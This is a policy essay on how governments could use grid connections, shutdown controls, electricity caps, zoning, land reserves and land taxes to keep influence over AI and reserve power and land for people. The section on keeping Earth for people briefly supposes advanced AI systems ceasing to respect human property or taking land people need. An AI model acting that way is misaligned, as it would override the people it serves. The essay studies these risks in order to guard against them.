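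Grids are short of capacity, so an early connection is valuable now. A regulator could move the 1 GW applicant up the queue in exchange for inspections and shutdown controls. This leverage would shrink as utilities built more lines and mostly disappear once the site had permanent service. If the right to draw power expired every few years, officials could review the conditions at each renewal, but lenders would charge more to finance a data centre with an uncertain supply.

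Ireland attached much stricter terms. In 2022 its grid operator froze new projects, exempting only those able to produce their own electricity, as Van de Graaf (2025) reports in *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race*. In December 2025 its regulator adopted a policy that lets large data centres connect if they provide generation or storage to match their demand. After a transition period, they must also cover 80% of their annual use with new Irish renewable electricity. For the 1 GW data centre, that would be about 7 TWh a year. Supplying it from wind farms that average 30% of their maximum output would take about 2,700 MW of capacity, roughly half the wind capacity Ireland has already built.

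The freeze did not undo contracts that companies had already signed, and data centres now use more than a fifth of Ireland's electricity. It also encouraged developers to seek gas connections for their own power stations. This was sensible for reliability, since a data centre with its own generation puts less strain on the grid, but it reduces the leverage that the energy-lever proposal depends on.

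Singapore decides how much capacity to offer before it chooses who gets it. After halting approvals in 2019, the government ran a competition and in 2023 awarded about 80 MW to four applicants. It has since offered at least 200 MW more, with extra for projects using new kinds of green energy. The two rounds total less than a third of the capacity sought for the 1 GW data centre. Some developers built across the border in Malaysia instead.

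Singapore's is the closest precedent for deciding how much computing a country should have. Officials compare applicants and can reject a safe project in favor of a better one. They currently judge projects on energy efficiency and economic benefit. A government could add a criterion such as how many public decisions the site's customers plan to automate, but nobody has tried this.

### The US federal rules in December 2026

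In October 2025 the US energy secretary directed FERC to consider national rules for customers above 20 MW. FERC asked for comments on several questions, including whether customers who agree to use less power when the grid is under strain should get faster studies, and whether 60 days would be enough to complete them. The docket is still open, and FERC has not yet made a formal proposal.

FERC has so far taken another route by ordering the six regional grid operators it regulates, on 18 June 2026, to justify or change their rules for large customers. The orders, described in White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules*, cover customers of at least 50 MW that connect to lines above 69 kilovolts. These customers would have to disclose similar applications, forecast their hourly demand, send the operator live data and install equipment for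 remote disconnection. They would also guarantee a minimum payment, so that other customers do not pay for lines built for a data centre that never opens.

An AI regulator could use those measures, but FERC's stated aim is to connect data centres faster, and it wants studies to take no more than 60 to 90 days. Its orders would therefore give officials more information about the 1 GW data centre but less time to consider it.

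FERC has also resisted giving grid operators more power to restrict data centres' electricity supply. PJM's independent market monitor proposed a queue that would keep large customers off the system until enough generation and transmission existed to serve them. FERC denied the monitor's complaint, according to the trade publication RTO Insider. On 9 October 2026 it rejected most of PJM's own plan to curtail large customers that had not brought matching new generation. Howland's *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (2026) reports that the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory. The decision leaves the issue largely to the states, according to SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026).

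The grid operators filed new proposals on 16 November. PJM now wants to study large customers and new power stations together in a single one-year review, while other operators focus on flexible demand, new generation and clearer costs (Howland, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, 2026). *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (Patel, 2026) describes the five sets of reforms as sweeping. Other parties have 30 days to comment, so the new rules are unlikely to be final before 2027.

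In its October decision, FERC thought PJM's plan to curtail data centres might be discriminatory, even though PJM's reason was closely connected to the grid. This suggests that a US court or regulator applying the same law would be even less likely to let a grid operator curtail a data centre because of its customers or the decisions its AI made. Congress or a state legislature would probably have to create that power explicitly.

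Supporters of energy levers acknowledge that legislators might weaken such a law, for example by setting the threshold too high, exempting established companies, or keeping disclosures so confidential that nobody can use them. Counting how often the law changed an outcome would show whether this had happened. If officials had reviewed 200 data centres in three years without refusing any of them, changing any terms or finding a false declaration, they would probably just be collecting paperwork.

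### Keeping watch after the site opens

A data centre might have new chips, new customers and a much more capable AI model five years after it opens. Supporters of the proposal therefore want companies to report important changes and renew their declarations periodically. Hydro-Québec's five-year rule, which imposes a financial penalty for undeclared cryptocurrency mining, is a limited precedent.

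The EU has the most developed system of regular reports. Operators of data centres with at least 500 kW of computing equipment must submit annual figures for energy, water and waste heat, and state whether they help to balance the grid. The public sees only aggregated results. Separately, the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation. Legal analysts cited by Tanner and colleagues take this to include a model's known or estimated energy consumption. Neither the data-centre reports nor the model documentation shows which models run in which building. A regulator could link the two by requiring each operator to list the main models it hosts.

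Annual energy reports would miss the changes that matter most to gradual disempowerment. If a customer stopped using a data centre to write advertisements and began using it to decide loan applications, electricity use might not change. The change of use itself would therefore have to trigger a report.

The share of work that an operator classes as essential would also be worth collecting every year. To plan for power shortages, an operator has to know which work it can delay and which it must keep running. If that share rose from 5% in the first year to 60% in the fifth, officials could still order a shutdown, but they would be much more reluctant to do it. The increase would be a sign that they were losing the ability to refuse AI even though their legal powers had not changed. An auditor would have to test the classification, because operators would have an incentive to exaggerate if essential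 work earned protection from power cuts.

### What happens when officials cut the power

Hydro-Québec can order blockchain customers to reduce their demand to 5% of their recent peak at two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. Under the same terms, the 1 GW data centre would have to cut its demand to 50 MW. If it normally ran at full load and the utility used all 300 hours, it would lose about 285,000 MWh, or 3.3% of its yearly electricity. Texas's law lets grid operators disconnect large customers during emergencies when the operators are already cutting power to others. The law applies to sites that connect after 2025, so there is little experience of using it.

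These powers protect the grid, which is different from restraining AI. Tanner and colleagues describe a trial at an Oracle data centre in which software cut the site's power use by 25% for three hours while the grid was under stress. The software slowed or paused less urgent work and sent users' questions to data centres in other regions, so the local grid got relief while much of the AI work continued elsewhere.

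Curtailment can help AI expand. Tanner and colleagues cite a Duke University study that found the US grid could supply roughly 100 GW of additional data centres, a hundred like the one in the example, without new power stations if they all limited their use during the few hours of highest demand. If a government made every new data centre curtailable and then approved more because the grid could cope, it would speed up the change it wanted to control.

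#### Power from behind the meter

Disconnecting a data centre from the grid does not necessarily switch it off. In July 2024, a fault on a power line in northern Virginia caused equipment at data centres to switch them to backup power, which cut demand on the grid by about 1.5 GW almost at once. A fault in the same area in July 2026 cut demand by more than 3 GW, the largest such event on record according to Mughees and colleagues. The sudden loss of so much demand disturbed the grid's voltage. If an official disconnected the 1 GW data centre, it might also switch automatically to backup power and keep its computers running.

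How long data centres could run without grid power depends on their generators. Diesel backup generators often have enough fuel for a day or two without deliveries. A gas power station with its own pipeline could keep a site running indefinitely. Behind-the-meter generation may supply most new US data centres within a few years. Pipeline contracts, pollution permits and turbine orders would reveal such a plant before it opened. Once it was running, subtracting the grid meter reading from the computers' power use would show how much power the site was generating.

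An effective rule would therefore limit the computers' total load, whatever the source of the power, and require a meter between the on-site generators and the computers. FERC's June orders are a small step in this direction. FERC found it unreasonable for large customers to subtract all their own generation from their demand when the grid operator calculates transmission charges, and it wants them to pay for some grid services according to their full demand. Its aim was to share costs fairly, but these charges can't be calculated without the full demand figure, which an AI regulator would also need. A government could also require a permit, with the same AI conditions, for any large power station that serves a data centre.

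Most data centres already have circuit breakers and emergency switches that staff can operate by hand. Supporters of the proposal suggest finding out where these are, who may use them and whether the computers would restart automatically. Cutting the power could also stop unrelated services, since one building may house both a dangerous system and a hospital's records. A government could use these controls to silence opponents, so supporters want clear grounds for a shutdown, a time limit and a review afterwards.

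Emergency powers are also weak against gradual disempowerment because it may never produce an emergency. The planning office in the earlier example lost its expertise over five years, and at no point would anyone have had grounds to cut off its AI supplier. Emergency powers might still help in negotiations. In Mohseni's bargaining model, people do better when they can credibly threaten the other side with a large loss. Conditions that come up for renewal give officials regular chances to use their leverage without declaring an emergency.

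### Limiting the total

Officials who judge data centres one at a time may never decide how much AI they want overall. Each project could meet every condition, and the fiftieth could look as reasonable as the first. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence in a similar way, through many choices that each make sense separately. To cap the total electricity supplied to data centres, a government would have to decide openly how much AI it wants.

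Cap-and-trade is a common way to run such a limit. A government issues a fixed number of permits, and companies that need more buy them from companies that need fewer. In the EU's carbon market, each permit allows a company to emit one tonne of carbon dioxide. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes permits for the power that AI uses, to reduce emissions and help smaller companies compete.

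Their scheme caps less than its name suggests. It covers the power that large companies use for inference and leaves out training entirely, because they consider a limit on training too harmful to research. Each company gets free allowances according to

$$A_i = O_i \times B \times C_i$$

$O_i$ is the amount of computing the company already does, $B$ is a benchmark for how much power each unit of computing should need, and $C_i$ is an adjustment that is normally 1. A company that does ten times as much computing therefore receives ten times as many allowances. In effect, the formula limits the power used per unit of computing but lets total power use grow.

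Bornstein and Bedi prove that companies would still do less computing under the scheme. In their model, a company weighs better AI performance against the cost of computing. If $a$ is the cost of one unit of computing, $b$ is the price of an allowance for it, and $k$ describes how performance improves with more computing, the company chooses

$$x^* = \left(\frac{k}{a+b}\right)^{\frac{1}{k+1}}$$

If $k$ is 1 and $a$ is 0.01, the company does 10 units of computing without the scheme, when $b$ is zero, and about 7.1 with it, when $b$ is 0.01. It does less under the scheme because each unit uses up an allowance it could have sold.

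However, the proof assumes that the company's allowances are fixed, while the actual formula gives more allowances to companies that grow, so the scheme could make AI more efficient without making it smaller. Suppose the company expects every extra unit of computing to earn it more allowances. If it uses exactly the benchmark amount of power, the new allowances cancel out the price $b$, and it goes back to 10 units. If it uses 20% less power than the benchmark, it earns more allowances than it uses and chooses about 11.5 units, more than it would without any scheme. Companies would wait a year or two for the extra allowances and so would value them somewhat less, which puts the likely result between these figures and 7.1.

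A government that wanted to cap data centres' electricity use would have to fix the total first. A limit of 100 TWh a year would leave room for 11 data centres of 1 GW running at full load, and the owner of a twelfth would have to buy permits from the others. Permit prices near zero would show that the limit was too loose to restrain anyone. If prices were very high, officials could expect more lobbying and more undeclared generators.

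Trading permits can concentrate influence because they go to whoever pays most. An AI company could outbid a university or a hospital, and one firm might collect most of the supply. Case-by-case conditions let officials consider who the customers are and how the site would affect the surrounding town. A government could combine the two approaches by setting a national total, limiting any one owner's share, and requiring each site to meet conditions. If the permits also expired every year, their owners would find it harder to claim a permanent right to the power.

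#### More computing from each megawatt-hour

Even a fixed limit on electricity would not hold AI constant. The energy needed for an AI task has recently fallen by at least a factor of ten each year, according to an IEA report summarised by the energy-industry publication Enlit. If that continued for three years, 100 TWh could run a thousand times as many of the same tasks. In practice, companies use some of the savings for harder tasks and have not used the rest to reduce their total consumption. *Plateau That Never Comes* (Gujral, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) examines sustainability reports from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Equinix and finds no commitment to limit absolute demand. As AI becomes cheaper to run, companies build it into search engines, office software and other products.

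Regulators could detect the change by asking operators for the number and type of their chips and how much computing they deliver per megawatt-hour. They could then set the limit in units of computing, which would mean tracking chips as well as electricity, or lower the electricity limit every year. But if the number of tasks per megawatt-hour rose tenfold each year, keeping the total number of tasks constant would mean cutting a 100 TWh limit to 10 TWh after one year and 1 TWh after two. No government is likely to do this, because the limit for the whole country would then be about a ninth of what the 1 GW data centre uses in a year.

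A cap on electricity is therefore much better at reserving it for people than at limiting what AI does. The cap would keep AI companies from taking more than 100 TWh from homes and other industries, however valuable their work became, but they could still use the electricity they had to replace more workers or officials.

### Data centres in orbit

A company that could put its computers in space would not need a grid connection. In November 2025 Google announced plans to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027 to test AI chips powered by sunlight. In January 2026 SpaceX asked US regulators for permission to operate up to a million satellites as data centres.

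Satellites replacing the 1 GW data centre would need about 3 square kilometres of solar panels. This assumes that the panels convert a quarter of the sunlight into electricity, which near the Earth delivers about 1.36 kW per square metre. The satellites would also need large radiators, because in a vacuum they can lose heat only by radiating it. Google expects launching such equipment to cost about as much as powering a data centre on the ground only if launch prices fall a long way, perhaps by the mid-2030s. For the next few years, gas turbines are a much easier way to avoid the grid.

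Orbital data centres would be hard to hide because governments and private companies track objects in orbit, and operators need licences to launch satellites and use radio frequencies. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, states must authorise and supervise what their companies do in space. A government could attach the same disclosure and inspection rules to those licences, with inspection before launch. It could not cut the satellites' power, but it could order ground stations in its territory to stop exchanging data with them. Users there would then lose direct access to the AI, although the computers could keep working for customers in other countries.

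## Deciding where data centres may go, and keeping land and power for people

As long as AI runs in buildings on land, governments can also influence it by deciding how land is used. Local governments make most of these decisions through zoning, which divides an area into districts and lists the permitted uses of each. Where data centres are a permitted use, officials must approve any plan that meets the written standards, but where they need special permission, an elected board can reject a plan it thinks would harm the area. Loudoun County in northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, began requiring special permission in March 2025.

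Governments can also impose a moratorium, which is a temporary ban on new approvals, usually while officials write permanent rules. They can protect farmland or housing land by forbidding other uses of it. A public body that owns a site can refuse to sell it, or lease it with conditions and an end date.

Most of these powers work only before construction. A council can refuse an application at little cost, but to close a working data centre it would probably have to compensate the owner. A lease is different because the tenant eventually has to ask for a renewal.

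### Moratoria and refusals in 2025 and 2026

By August 2026, most US states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause data centre construction, according to *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026). State governments have been more hesitant. *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that Maine's legislature approved an 18-month pause on data centres above 20 MW, but the governor vetoed it after lawmakers declined to exempt a redevelopment project in the town of Jay.

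On 14 July 2026, New York became the first state with a moratorium when Governor Kathy Hochul paused state environmental permits for data centres able to draw 50 MW or more. The pause lasts until the state finishes studying the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and nearby communities. Hochul expects the study to take about a year, but Foley's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes that her order has no deadline. The order has large gaps. MeriTalk SLG's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year* reports that local permits can continue and that projects with complete state applications are unaffected. Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (2026) reports that a stricter bill was on its way to Hochul in early December.

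The pause in Texas was shorter. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott halted approvals until the state had audited every data centre that wanted a grid connection, because he feared that rising demand would make the grid unreliable. About 300 large projects faced delays, but KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) found that the directive did not cover many others. Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026) reports that environmental regulators were reviewing permits again by mid-November.

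Loudoun County, Virginia, has been turning against the data centre industry in stages. In September its supervisors postponed a vote on a proposal to stop 23 projects already in progress (Fitzgerald and Yurrita, 2026, *Loudoun County delays vote on proposal*). In October Amazon dropped a site in Ashburn that residents and officials had fought. In November the supervisors paused approvals of data centres and electrical substations for 12 months (Cornfield, 2026, *Virginia’s Loudoun County Pauses Data Centers Building for 12 Months*). Officials in Stafford County, also in Virginia, had concluded in July that a moratorium there was not legally feasible (Potomac Local News, 2026, *Stafford County Processes 11 Data Center Applications*). If the same legal limits apply in Loudoun, a developer could challenge its pause in court.

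Voters have been more consistent than officials. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that they favoured limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on 3 November 2026. They approved five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoria. In Wilmington, Ohio, they rejected four proposals to rezone residential land for industry, which would have allowed data centres there. Voters in Grove City, Ohio, gave themselves the right to approve or reject any development that would use more than 50 acres, 20 MW of electricity or 500,000 gallons of water a day.

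#### Whether the building stopped or moved

Opponents have stopped many individual projects. Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) counts at least $260 billion of planned investment cancelled after sustained local opposition, half of it between July and September. About half of the projects that met local opposition during the year were cancelled. Other estimates are lower. Relae, which also tracks cancellations, puts the July to September total at $64 billion across 16 projects, according to McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026). Local governments refused seven of these, zoning bans stopped four, and developers withdrew five. Such totals are uncertain, partly because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned spending.

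Even the higher total does not measure how much the cancellations will reduce the computing capacity that companies build. The largest technology companies expect to spend more than $800 billion on data centres and AI in 2026, while spending on the cancelled projects would have been spread over several years. A company that loses one site can also build in the next county, and the original project would still count as cancelled.

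The city's refusal to annex the site did not end Project Blue, a data centre planned outside Tucson, Arizona. Annexation would have given the site access to city water, but the city council voted unanimously against it in August 2025. The developer switched to a cooling system that needs much less water and continued to pursue the same site under the county's rules. Singapore's limits on data centres had earlier led some developers to build across the border in Malaysia.

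To find out whether refusals reduce total computing capacity, a researcher could follow each cancelled project for two or three years and record whether the same company or customer obtained similar capacity elsewhere. If most did, local bans would be changing where AI runs but not how much.

### Whether local opposition is real influence

Real councils and voters refused many data centres in 2026, unlike the council in the invented planning-office example, which wanted to refuse one and could not. People have therefore not yet lost this kind of influence. Opposition works because companies need sites and local politicians need votes. According to Data Center Watch, candidates in several states have blamed election defeats on their support for data centres.

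But controlling a site doesn't let residents decide how institutions use AI. Hochul promoted AI within New York's state government in the same period that she paused data centre construction. If a town bans data centres, an AI system running in another state could still decide its residents' loan applications.

Opponents' reasons also affect how long their influence will last. Most object to higher electricity bills, noise, water use and the loss of land. Some go further, including the New York coalition NY Renews (2026), which also says that data centres threaten jobs. A company can address many local objections by paying for new power lines or using less water, and the opposition may then fade. A company would find it much harder to satisfy residents who objected to AI replacing people.

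Grove City's rule may therefore preserve more of residents' influence than a permanent ban would. Once a ban is in place, developers have little reason to offer residents anything except in return for repeal. Because Grove City's rule requires each large developer to win a vote, residents can ask for a shorter lease, public reporting or a share of the income. They could also waste this power by approving any project that promised lower taxes.

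### The dispute over US federal land

A government that owns a site can set terms that would be hard to impose through zoning. When Meta planned a data centre on farmland near the Dutch town of Zeewolde, the national government owned part of the site. The town council approved the plan in December 2021. A local party that opposed it won the next council election, and the Dutch senate asked the government not to sell its part yet. Meta dropped the plan in July 2022.

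The US government has been trying to attract data centres to its land. In January 2025 President Biden ordered the Defense and Energy departments to find federal sites to lease to AI developers, and the Trump administration continued the effort under its own policy. The Energy Department identified 16 possible sites in April 2025 and in July chose four for the first projects: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. These are research or former nuclear weapons sites, where a data centre would displace few people and could use existing power infrastructure.

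AI Now Institute's *Restrict Data Centers on Federal Land* opposes all leases of federal land for data centres. AI Now, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues that the AI boom has brought no clear public benefit and that nobody has worked out how to supply data centres reliably, so there is little reason to lease public land to private companies.

For someone concerned about gradual disempowerment, the terms of a lease matter more than who owns the land. A 15-year lease that required inspections, limited sales of computing to government agencies and returned the site to the public at the end would give the government more leverage than it has over a data centre on private land, while a 99-year lease without conditions would give it almost none. AI Now's ban would prevent bad leases, but companies would build on private land instead, where the government could not set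 terms as a landlord. The case for a ban is stronger if officials mainly want to speed up construction, because they are then unlikely to demand much from companies.

### How much land AI needs

The campus in Abilene, Texas, which will draw about 1.2 GW, covers 4 to 5 square kilometres. A 1 GW campus therefore needs a few square kilometres for its buildings, roads and electrical equipment.

Its power supply can need far more. Solar panels produce their full output only in strong sunlight, and over a year they might average 25% of it. To supply 1 GW on average, a company would need 4 GW of panels. At 2.5 hectares per megawatt, the area is

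$$\frac{1{,}000\ \text{MW}}{0.25} \times 2.5\ \text{ha/MW} = 10{,}000\ \text{ha} = 100\ \text{km}^2$$

The company would also need batteries or another source of power at night. Solar is close to the worst case for land, since gas and nuclear power stations take up much less space and farmers can keep working between wind turbines.

The United States has about 3.56 million square kilometres of farmland. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid, 2026) cites forecasts that data centres could use 9% to 17% of the country's electricity by 2030. If the country used 4,500 TWh that year, 17% would be an average of about 87 GW.

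| Data centres supplied by solar power | Land for panels | Share of US farmland |
|---|---|---|
| One 1 GW campus | 100 km² | 0.003% |
| All US data centres in 2030, high forecast | 8,700 km² | 0.25% |
| Data centres averaging 356 GW | 35,600 km² | 1% |
| Data centres averaging 3,560 GW | 356,000 km² | 10% |

US farmers already use more than 100,000 square kilometres to grow maize for ethanol, so even the high forecast for 2030 would not threaten the national food supply. That conclusion would change somewhere near the last row, where data centres average 3,560 GW and use about as much electricity as the whole world generated in 2024. US data centres would reach that level about 27 years after 2030 if their consumption doubled every five years, or about 11 years after if it doubled every two.

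Small countries would reach their limits much sooner. In Singapore, where cloud keeps solar panels to about 14% of their full output, supplying a 1 GW campus with solar power would take nearly 180 square kilometres, or about a quarter of the country.

In most larger countries, permission and location matter much more than total area. As of May 2026, data centres requesting nearly 12 GW were waiting for grid connections in New York, according to Linklaters' *New York Becomes First U.S. State to Impose a Statewide Data Center*. At 5 square kilometres per gigawatt, they would cover about 60 square kilometres, or 0.05% of the state's land. New York has enough land for them, but developers cannot use it without permits and grid connections.

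High land prices would not stop AI companies from building data centres either. If a 1 GW campus costs $40 billion and covers 5 square kilometres, paying $1 million an acre for the land would add only about 3% to the cost. That price per acre is more than 200 times the average for US farmland. AI companies can therefore outbid farmers and most housebuilders in places with good grid connections, even while the country has far more land than the companies need. Officials can use zoning to prevent this in particular places without waiting for a national land shortage.

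### Whether data centres raise household bills

A new data centre can lower or raise electricity prices for everyone else, depending on whether the grid has enough spare capacity to supply it. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on lines and power stations, sells 10 TWh, and charges all customers the same price to recover the cost. A data centre then buys another 5 TWh.

| Situation | Yearly cost | Sales | Cost per MWh |
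|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data centre | $1.0 billion | 10 TWh | $100 |
| The grid has spare capacity | $1.0 billion | 15 TWh | $67 |
| The utility needs new equipment costing $0.8 billion a year | $1.8 billion | 15 TWh | $120 |
| The data centre closes after the utility has built it | $1.8 billion | 10 TWh | $180 |

Researchers have found evidence for both effects. In 2025, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that US states where electricity demand grew fastest between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price increases, with more customers sharing the fixed costs.

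The independent market monitor for PJM, whose region includes Virginia, reached a more worrying conclusion, calculating that existing and forecast data-centre demand had added $9.3 billion to the cost of PJM's auction for the year beginning in June 2025. In these auctions, PJM pays power stations to be available in a future year. The increase is about $140 for each of the region's 67 million people, although businesses pay part of it.

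These findings are compatible because Berkeley Lab's data ended before PJM's higher payments began, and rising demand can lower prices while there is spare capacity and raise them after it runs out. In 2024 Virginia's legislative auditors found that data centres were paying their share of costs under existing rates, but warned that continued growth could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040, before inflation.

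ITIF's *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* argues that electricity prices rise because of market rules, not data-centre demand itself. ITIF, a think tank partly funded by technology companies, points out that similar growth has raised prices in some regions but not in others. Where utilities pay generators according to forecasts of demand, households can pay more before anyone has built a data centre. The same growth does not cause the same jump in prices where generators earn money only for the electricity they deliver.

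This shows that governments can prevent many of the increases, but households may still face them under current rules. Even without payments based on forecasts, somebody would have to pay for new power stations if demand outgrew supply.

A separate tariff can make the data centre pay those costs. In the example with new equipment, the data centre could pay the extra $0.8 billion while everyone else still paid $100 per MWh. The utility would also need a long contract with the data centre, so that other customers did not have to pay if it closed. Ohio adopted such terms for the utility AEP Ohio in July 2025. For up to 12 years, new data centres above 25 MW must pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, even if they use less. Requests for connections then fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW, which suggests that many had been speculative.

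### Reserving power and land for people

Fair tariffs do not determine who keeps electricity during a shortage. When a grid runs short, engineers usually disconnect neighbourhoods in turn, except for lines that serve hospitals and other essential sites. During the Texas winter storm of February 2021, more than four million homes and businesses lost power, and the state counted 246 deaths. Texas has since gained the authority to disconnect data centres, which could reduce the harm in a future storm. The size of the reduction would depend on whether the data centres had brought new power stations with them.

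Giving households priority in a shortage works best when data centres are also required to add supply. Suppose homes and ordinary businesses need 70 GW in a cold spell and the working power stations can supply only 60, leaving the grid 10 GW short. If 15 GW of data centres join without any new supply, the shortage grows to 25 GW, and disconnecting them only brings it back to 10. If they had paid for power stations that could deliver 12 GW in the cold, disconnecting them would leave 72 GW for everyone else, and nobody's heating would have to go off.

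A government might also have to protect people from high prices, since a family that cannot pay for electricity has no heating even if the grid works. It could guarantee each household a basic amount at a fixed price. At 300 kWh a month, about 130 million US households would need 470 TWh a year, roughly a ninth of the country's electricity. This would run a refrigerator, lights and small appliances, but not electric heating in a cold winter. The government would also have to decide who paid the difference when the market price rose. If it charged data centres, it would need a way to fund the guarantee if they left.

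Land needs a different kind of protection, because a field is hard to restore after somebody has built on it. British Columbia's Agricultural Land Reserve, created in 1973, covers about 46,000 square kilometres. Owners generally need a provincial commission's permission to use land in the reserve for anything but farming. Some US states and charities instead pay farmers to permanently give up the right to develop their land. This is fairer to farmers, but it would become expensive near a grid connection that AI companies wanted.

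Wilmington's voters kept four sites residential rather than opening them to data centres, but this will help house families only if someone builds homes there. A council could check this by counting the homes completed on protected land each year. If the land stayed empty while rents rose, that would suggest the policy was blocking AI without helping people.

### Keeping Earth, or part of it, for people

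Some people have imagined reserving much larger areas for people. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon and the rocket company Blue Origin, wants to move heavy industry into space and keep Earth mainly for homes and light industry. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark imagines a world split into zones for machines, for people, and for both. Advanced AI stays out of the human zones, whose owners have become rich by selling some of their land to machines.

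Such proposals are attractive because an expanding AI economy might have to give up very little to leave the reserved part for people. Earth intercepts about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so if AI could build its power plants and computers elsewhere in the solar system, it could leave Earth alone and still have almost all of the available energy. Moving heavy computing off the planet would also move its waste heat, which would eventually limit growth if the computing stayed on Earth.

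Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, disputes that a reservation for people would be safe just because it is small. In a 2024 essay he compares Earth's share of the Sun's light to $77 out of a billionaire's $170 billion fortune. The billionaire would not miss the money, but he still might not give it to a stranger who asks. Yudkowsky is writing about AI systems that do not care about people. His comparison is weaker if people secure the reservation in law while companies and governments still need their cooperation, because people would not be asking for a gift, but they would still need a way to enforce that law later. Tegmark has a similar doubt about his own scenario, since the machines might stop respecting human property.

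The history of the Black Hills is a reason to take this doubt seriously. In the Fort Laramie Treaty of 1868, the United States set them aside as part of a reservation for the Sioux. Prospectors found gold there in 1874, and Congress took the land in 1877. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed compensation, but the Sioux have refused the money and still want the land. The reservation failed when the land became valuable to people with more power than the Sioux. A human zone would likewise be hardest to protect if AI systems came to need its land, though their need for space might never grow that large.

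A secure supply of land and electricity directly protects people's subsistence but only partly protects their influence. It helps them resist pressure, because workers who know their homes will stay warm can strike for longer, and a town with secure farmland can turn down a bad offer from a developer. But AI companies do not need a household's guaranteed 300 kWh, so the household cannot bargain by withholding it. Residents can bargain over a site that a company wants, provided they can still refuse it.

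## Owning and taxing the resources so that people share the income

Guaranteeing households a supply of electricity does not give them a share of what AI companies earn using the rest of it. Governments have four main ways to collect some of those earnings. A land value tax charges landowners a yearly percentage of what their land would be worth with nothing built on it. A charge on scarce power or grid capacity collects the scarcity rent from companies that want electricity sooner than the grid can deliver it. Public ownership means that a state or town owns land, power stations or shares in AI companies, and can pay residents a dividend. Taxes on AI capital or output collect money from those who own the machines or buy their work.

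A government could use all four at once. They differ in how much money they can raise, how easily companies can avoid them, and whether they give people a say over AI or only income.

### How much a land value tax can collect

A tax on buildings discourages construction, but landowners cannot respond to a land tax by making less land or moving it abroad. *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, a US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) chapter by Korinek and Lockwood, therefore argues that a government could tax pure rents, the income from owning things in fixed supply, at close to 100% without discouraging investment. Besides land, their examples of such things include radio spectrum, satellite orbits and datasets that nobody can reproduce. They expect taxes on these rents to become more valuable as wages shrink.

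Rents are hard to tell from ordinary returns. The known deposits of rare earths look fixed, but people prospect for more when prices are high, so a heavy tax would reduce the supply. A data centre may be very profitable because it owns a scarce grid connection, or because its investors took a risk that usually fails. An assessor valuing land has to separate the value of the plot itself from the value of everything the owner has added, such as drainage or a substation.

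Revenue also has a ceiling, because buyers pay less for land that carries a tax. If a plot earns rent $R$ a year, investors want a return of $r$, and the tax rate is $t$, then

$$\text{price} = \frac{R}{r+t} \qquad\qquad \text{tax revenue} = \frac{t}{r+t}\,R$$

Suppose a plot of land earns $10,000 a year in rent and investors want a 5% annual return. Without a tax, the plot sells for $200,000. An annual tax of 5% of the plot's price lowers that price to $100,000 and collects $5,000 a year. A 45% tax lowers the price to $20,000 and collects $9,000 a year. No tax rate collects more than the $10,000 of rent.

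In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel apply this ceiling to the whole economy. Owners of natural resources receive about 5% of the world's income from them, so taxes on those resources cannot raise more than that. In the United States, where the economy is about $32 trillion, a 5% share would raise $1.6 trillion, or $4,700 per person, if the government took all the rent from farmers and homeowners as well as AI companies. If AI made the economy ten times larger and the share stayed the same, each person would get $47,000. People could live well on that while 95% of income went elsewhere, so a land tax could prevent absolute disempowerment but do little about relative disempowerment. Trammell and Patel expect the resource share to rise eventually, if solar panels and robot factories fill the world, but think this could take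 a long time.

AI companies would pay only a small part of a land tax today. At $1 million an acre, a 5% tax on the land under the $40 billion campus in the previous section would come to $62 million a year, or 0.15% of the building cost.

### When a home stands on land that AI companies want

The same tax could burden residents much more. Suppose a retired couple own a house on a quarter of an acre. The land is worth $50,000, so a 3% tax costs them $1,500 a year. Then developers start offering $1 million an acre for data-centre sites nearby. The couple's land rises in value to $250,000 and their tax bill to $7,500, but their pension stays the same. They could sell for $200,000 more than before, but they would lose their home. A very high land tax would also take away much of this gain, because it lowers the price that buyers will pay.

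Several exemptions would help, but each has a weakness. For example, an assessor could value land only for the uses that zoning allows, so that bids from data centres would not raise valuations on a residential street. This protection would end if the council rezoned the street, and a council that depended on land tax would have an incentive to do so because it would collect five times as much.

A government could instead exempt the first $250,000 of land value under each person's main home. Companies could not claim the exemption, and the couple would pay nothing. But if land prices kept rising, officials would have to keep raising the limit.

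British Columbia lets many older homeowners postpone their property tax until they sell or die. The owners can stay in their homes, but the unpaid tax reduces what their heirs inherit. California limits the yearly rise in a property's taxable value to 2% until the owner sells, which protects residents well but also protects businesses. An AI company that bought land early could pay tax on an outdated value for decades.

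None of these measures protects tenants, whose landlord can sell the building to a developer. Tenants would need long leases, or housing on land that a public body has promised not to sell.

### From a power charge to a payment per person

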